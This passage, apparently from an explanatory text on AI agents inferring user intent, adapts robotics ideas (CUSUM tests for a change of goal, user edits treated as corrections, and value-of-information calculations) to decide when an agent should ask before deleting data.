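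As with a robot, a user's silence suggests approval only if the user could see what the agent did, and the user may have closed the window. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) applies a similar rule to characters in stories, whose beliefs change only in response to what they could observe.

The CUSUM test for a change of goal can still work, but it needs stronger evidence from each observation. In the kitchen, it took an average of 13 movements to detect a switch, and few users would send 13 messages before expecting a response to the change. But a single message can be much more informative than a movement. A message that is 100 times as likely under the new goal as under the old one adds 4.6 to the sum, which immediately passes the threshold of 3.

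A user's edits to an agent's work closely resemble physical corrections to a robot. The agent can compare its own version of a file with the user's, much as Bajcsy and colleagues' robot compared the planned path with the corrected one. It also has to allow for accidental edits, since an automatic code formatter can change hundreds of lines in ways that don't reflect the user's preferences. A short wait before updating, like the sampling delay in intermittent control, would let the agent treat "make it blue" and "sorry, green" as one request.

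The value of an observation applies most directly here, because the assistant can observe by asking the user a question. Suppose the agent is again 80% sure that the user wants it to delete duplicates. The right action is worth 1 and asking a question subtracts 0.4, so asking first is worth 0.6. If wrongly deleting customer records loses 10, deleting at once is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, and the agent should ask. If the agent has a backup and a mistake loses only 0.5, deleting at once is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the agent should delete without asking. A threshold on confidence alone would treat both cases the same way, since the agent is 80% sure in each.
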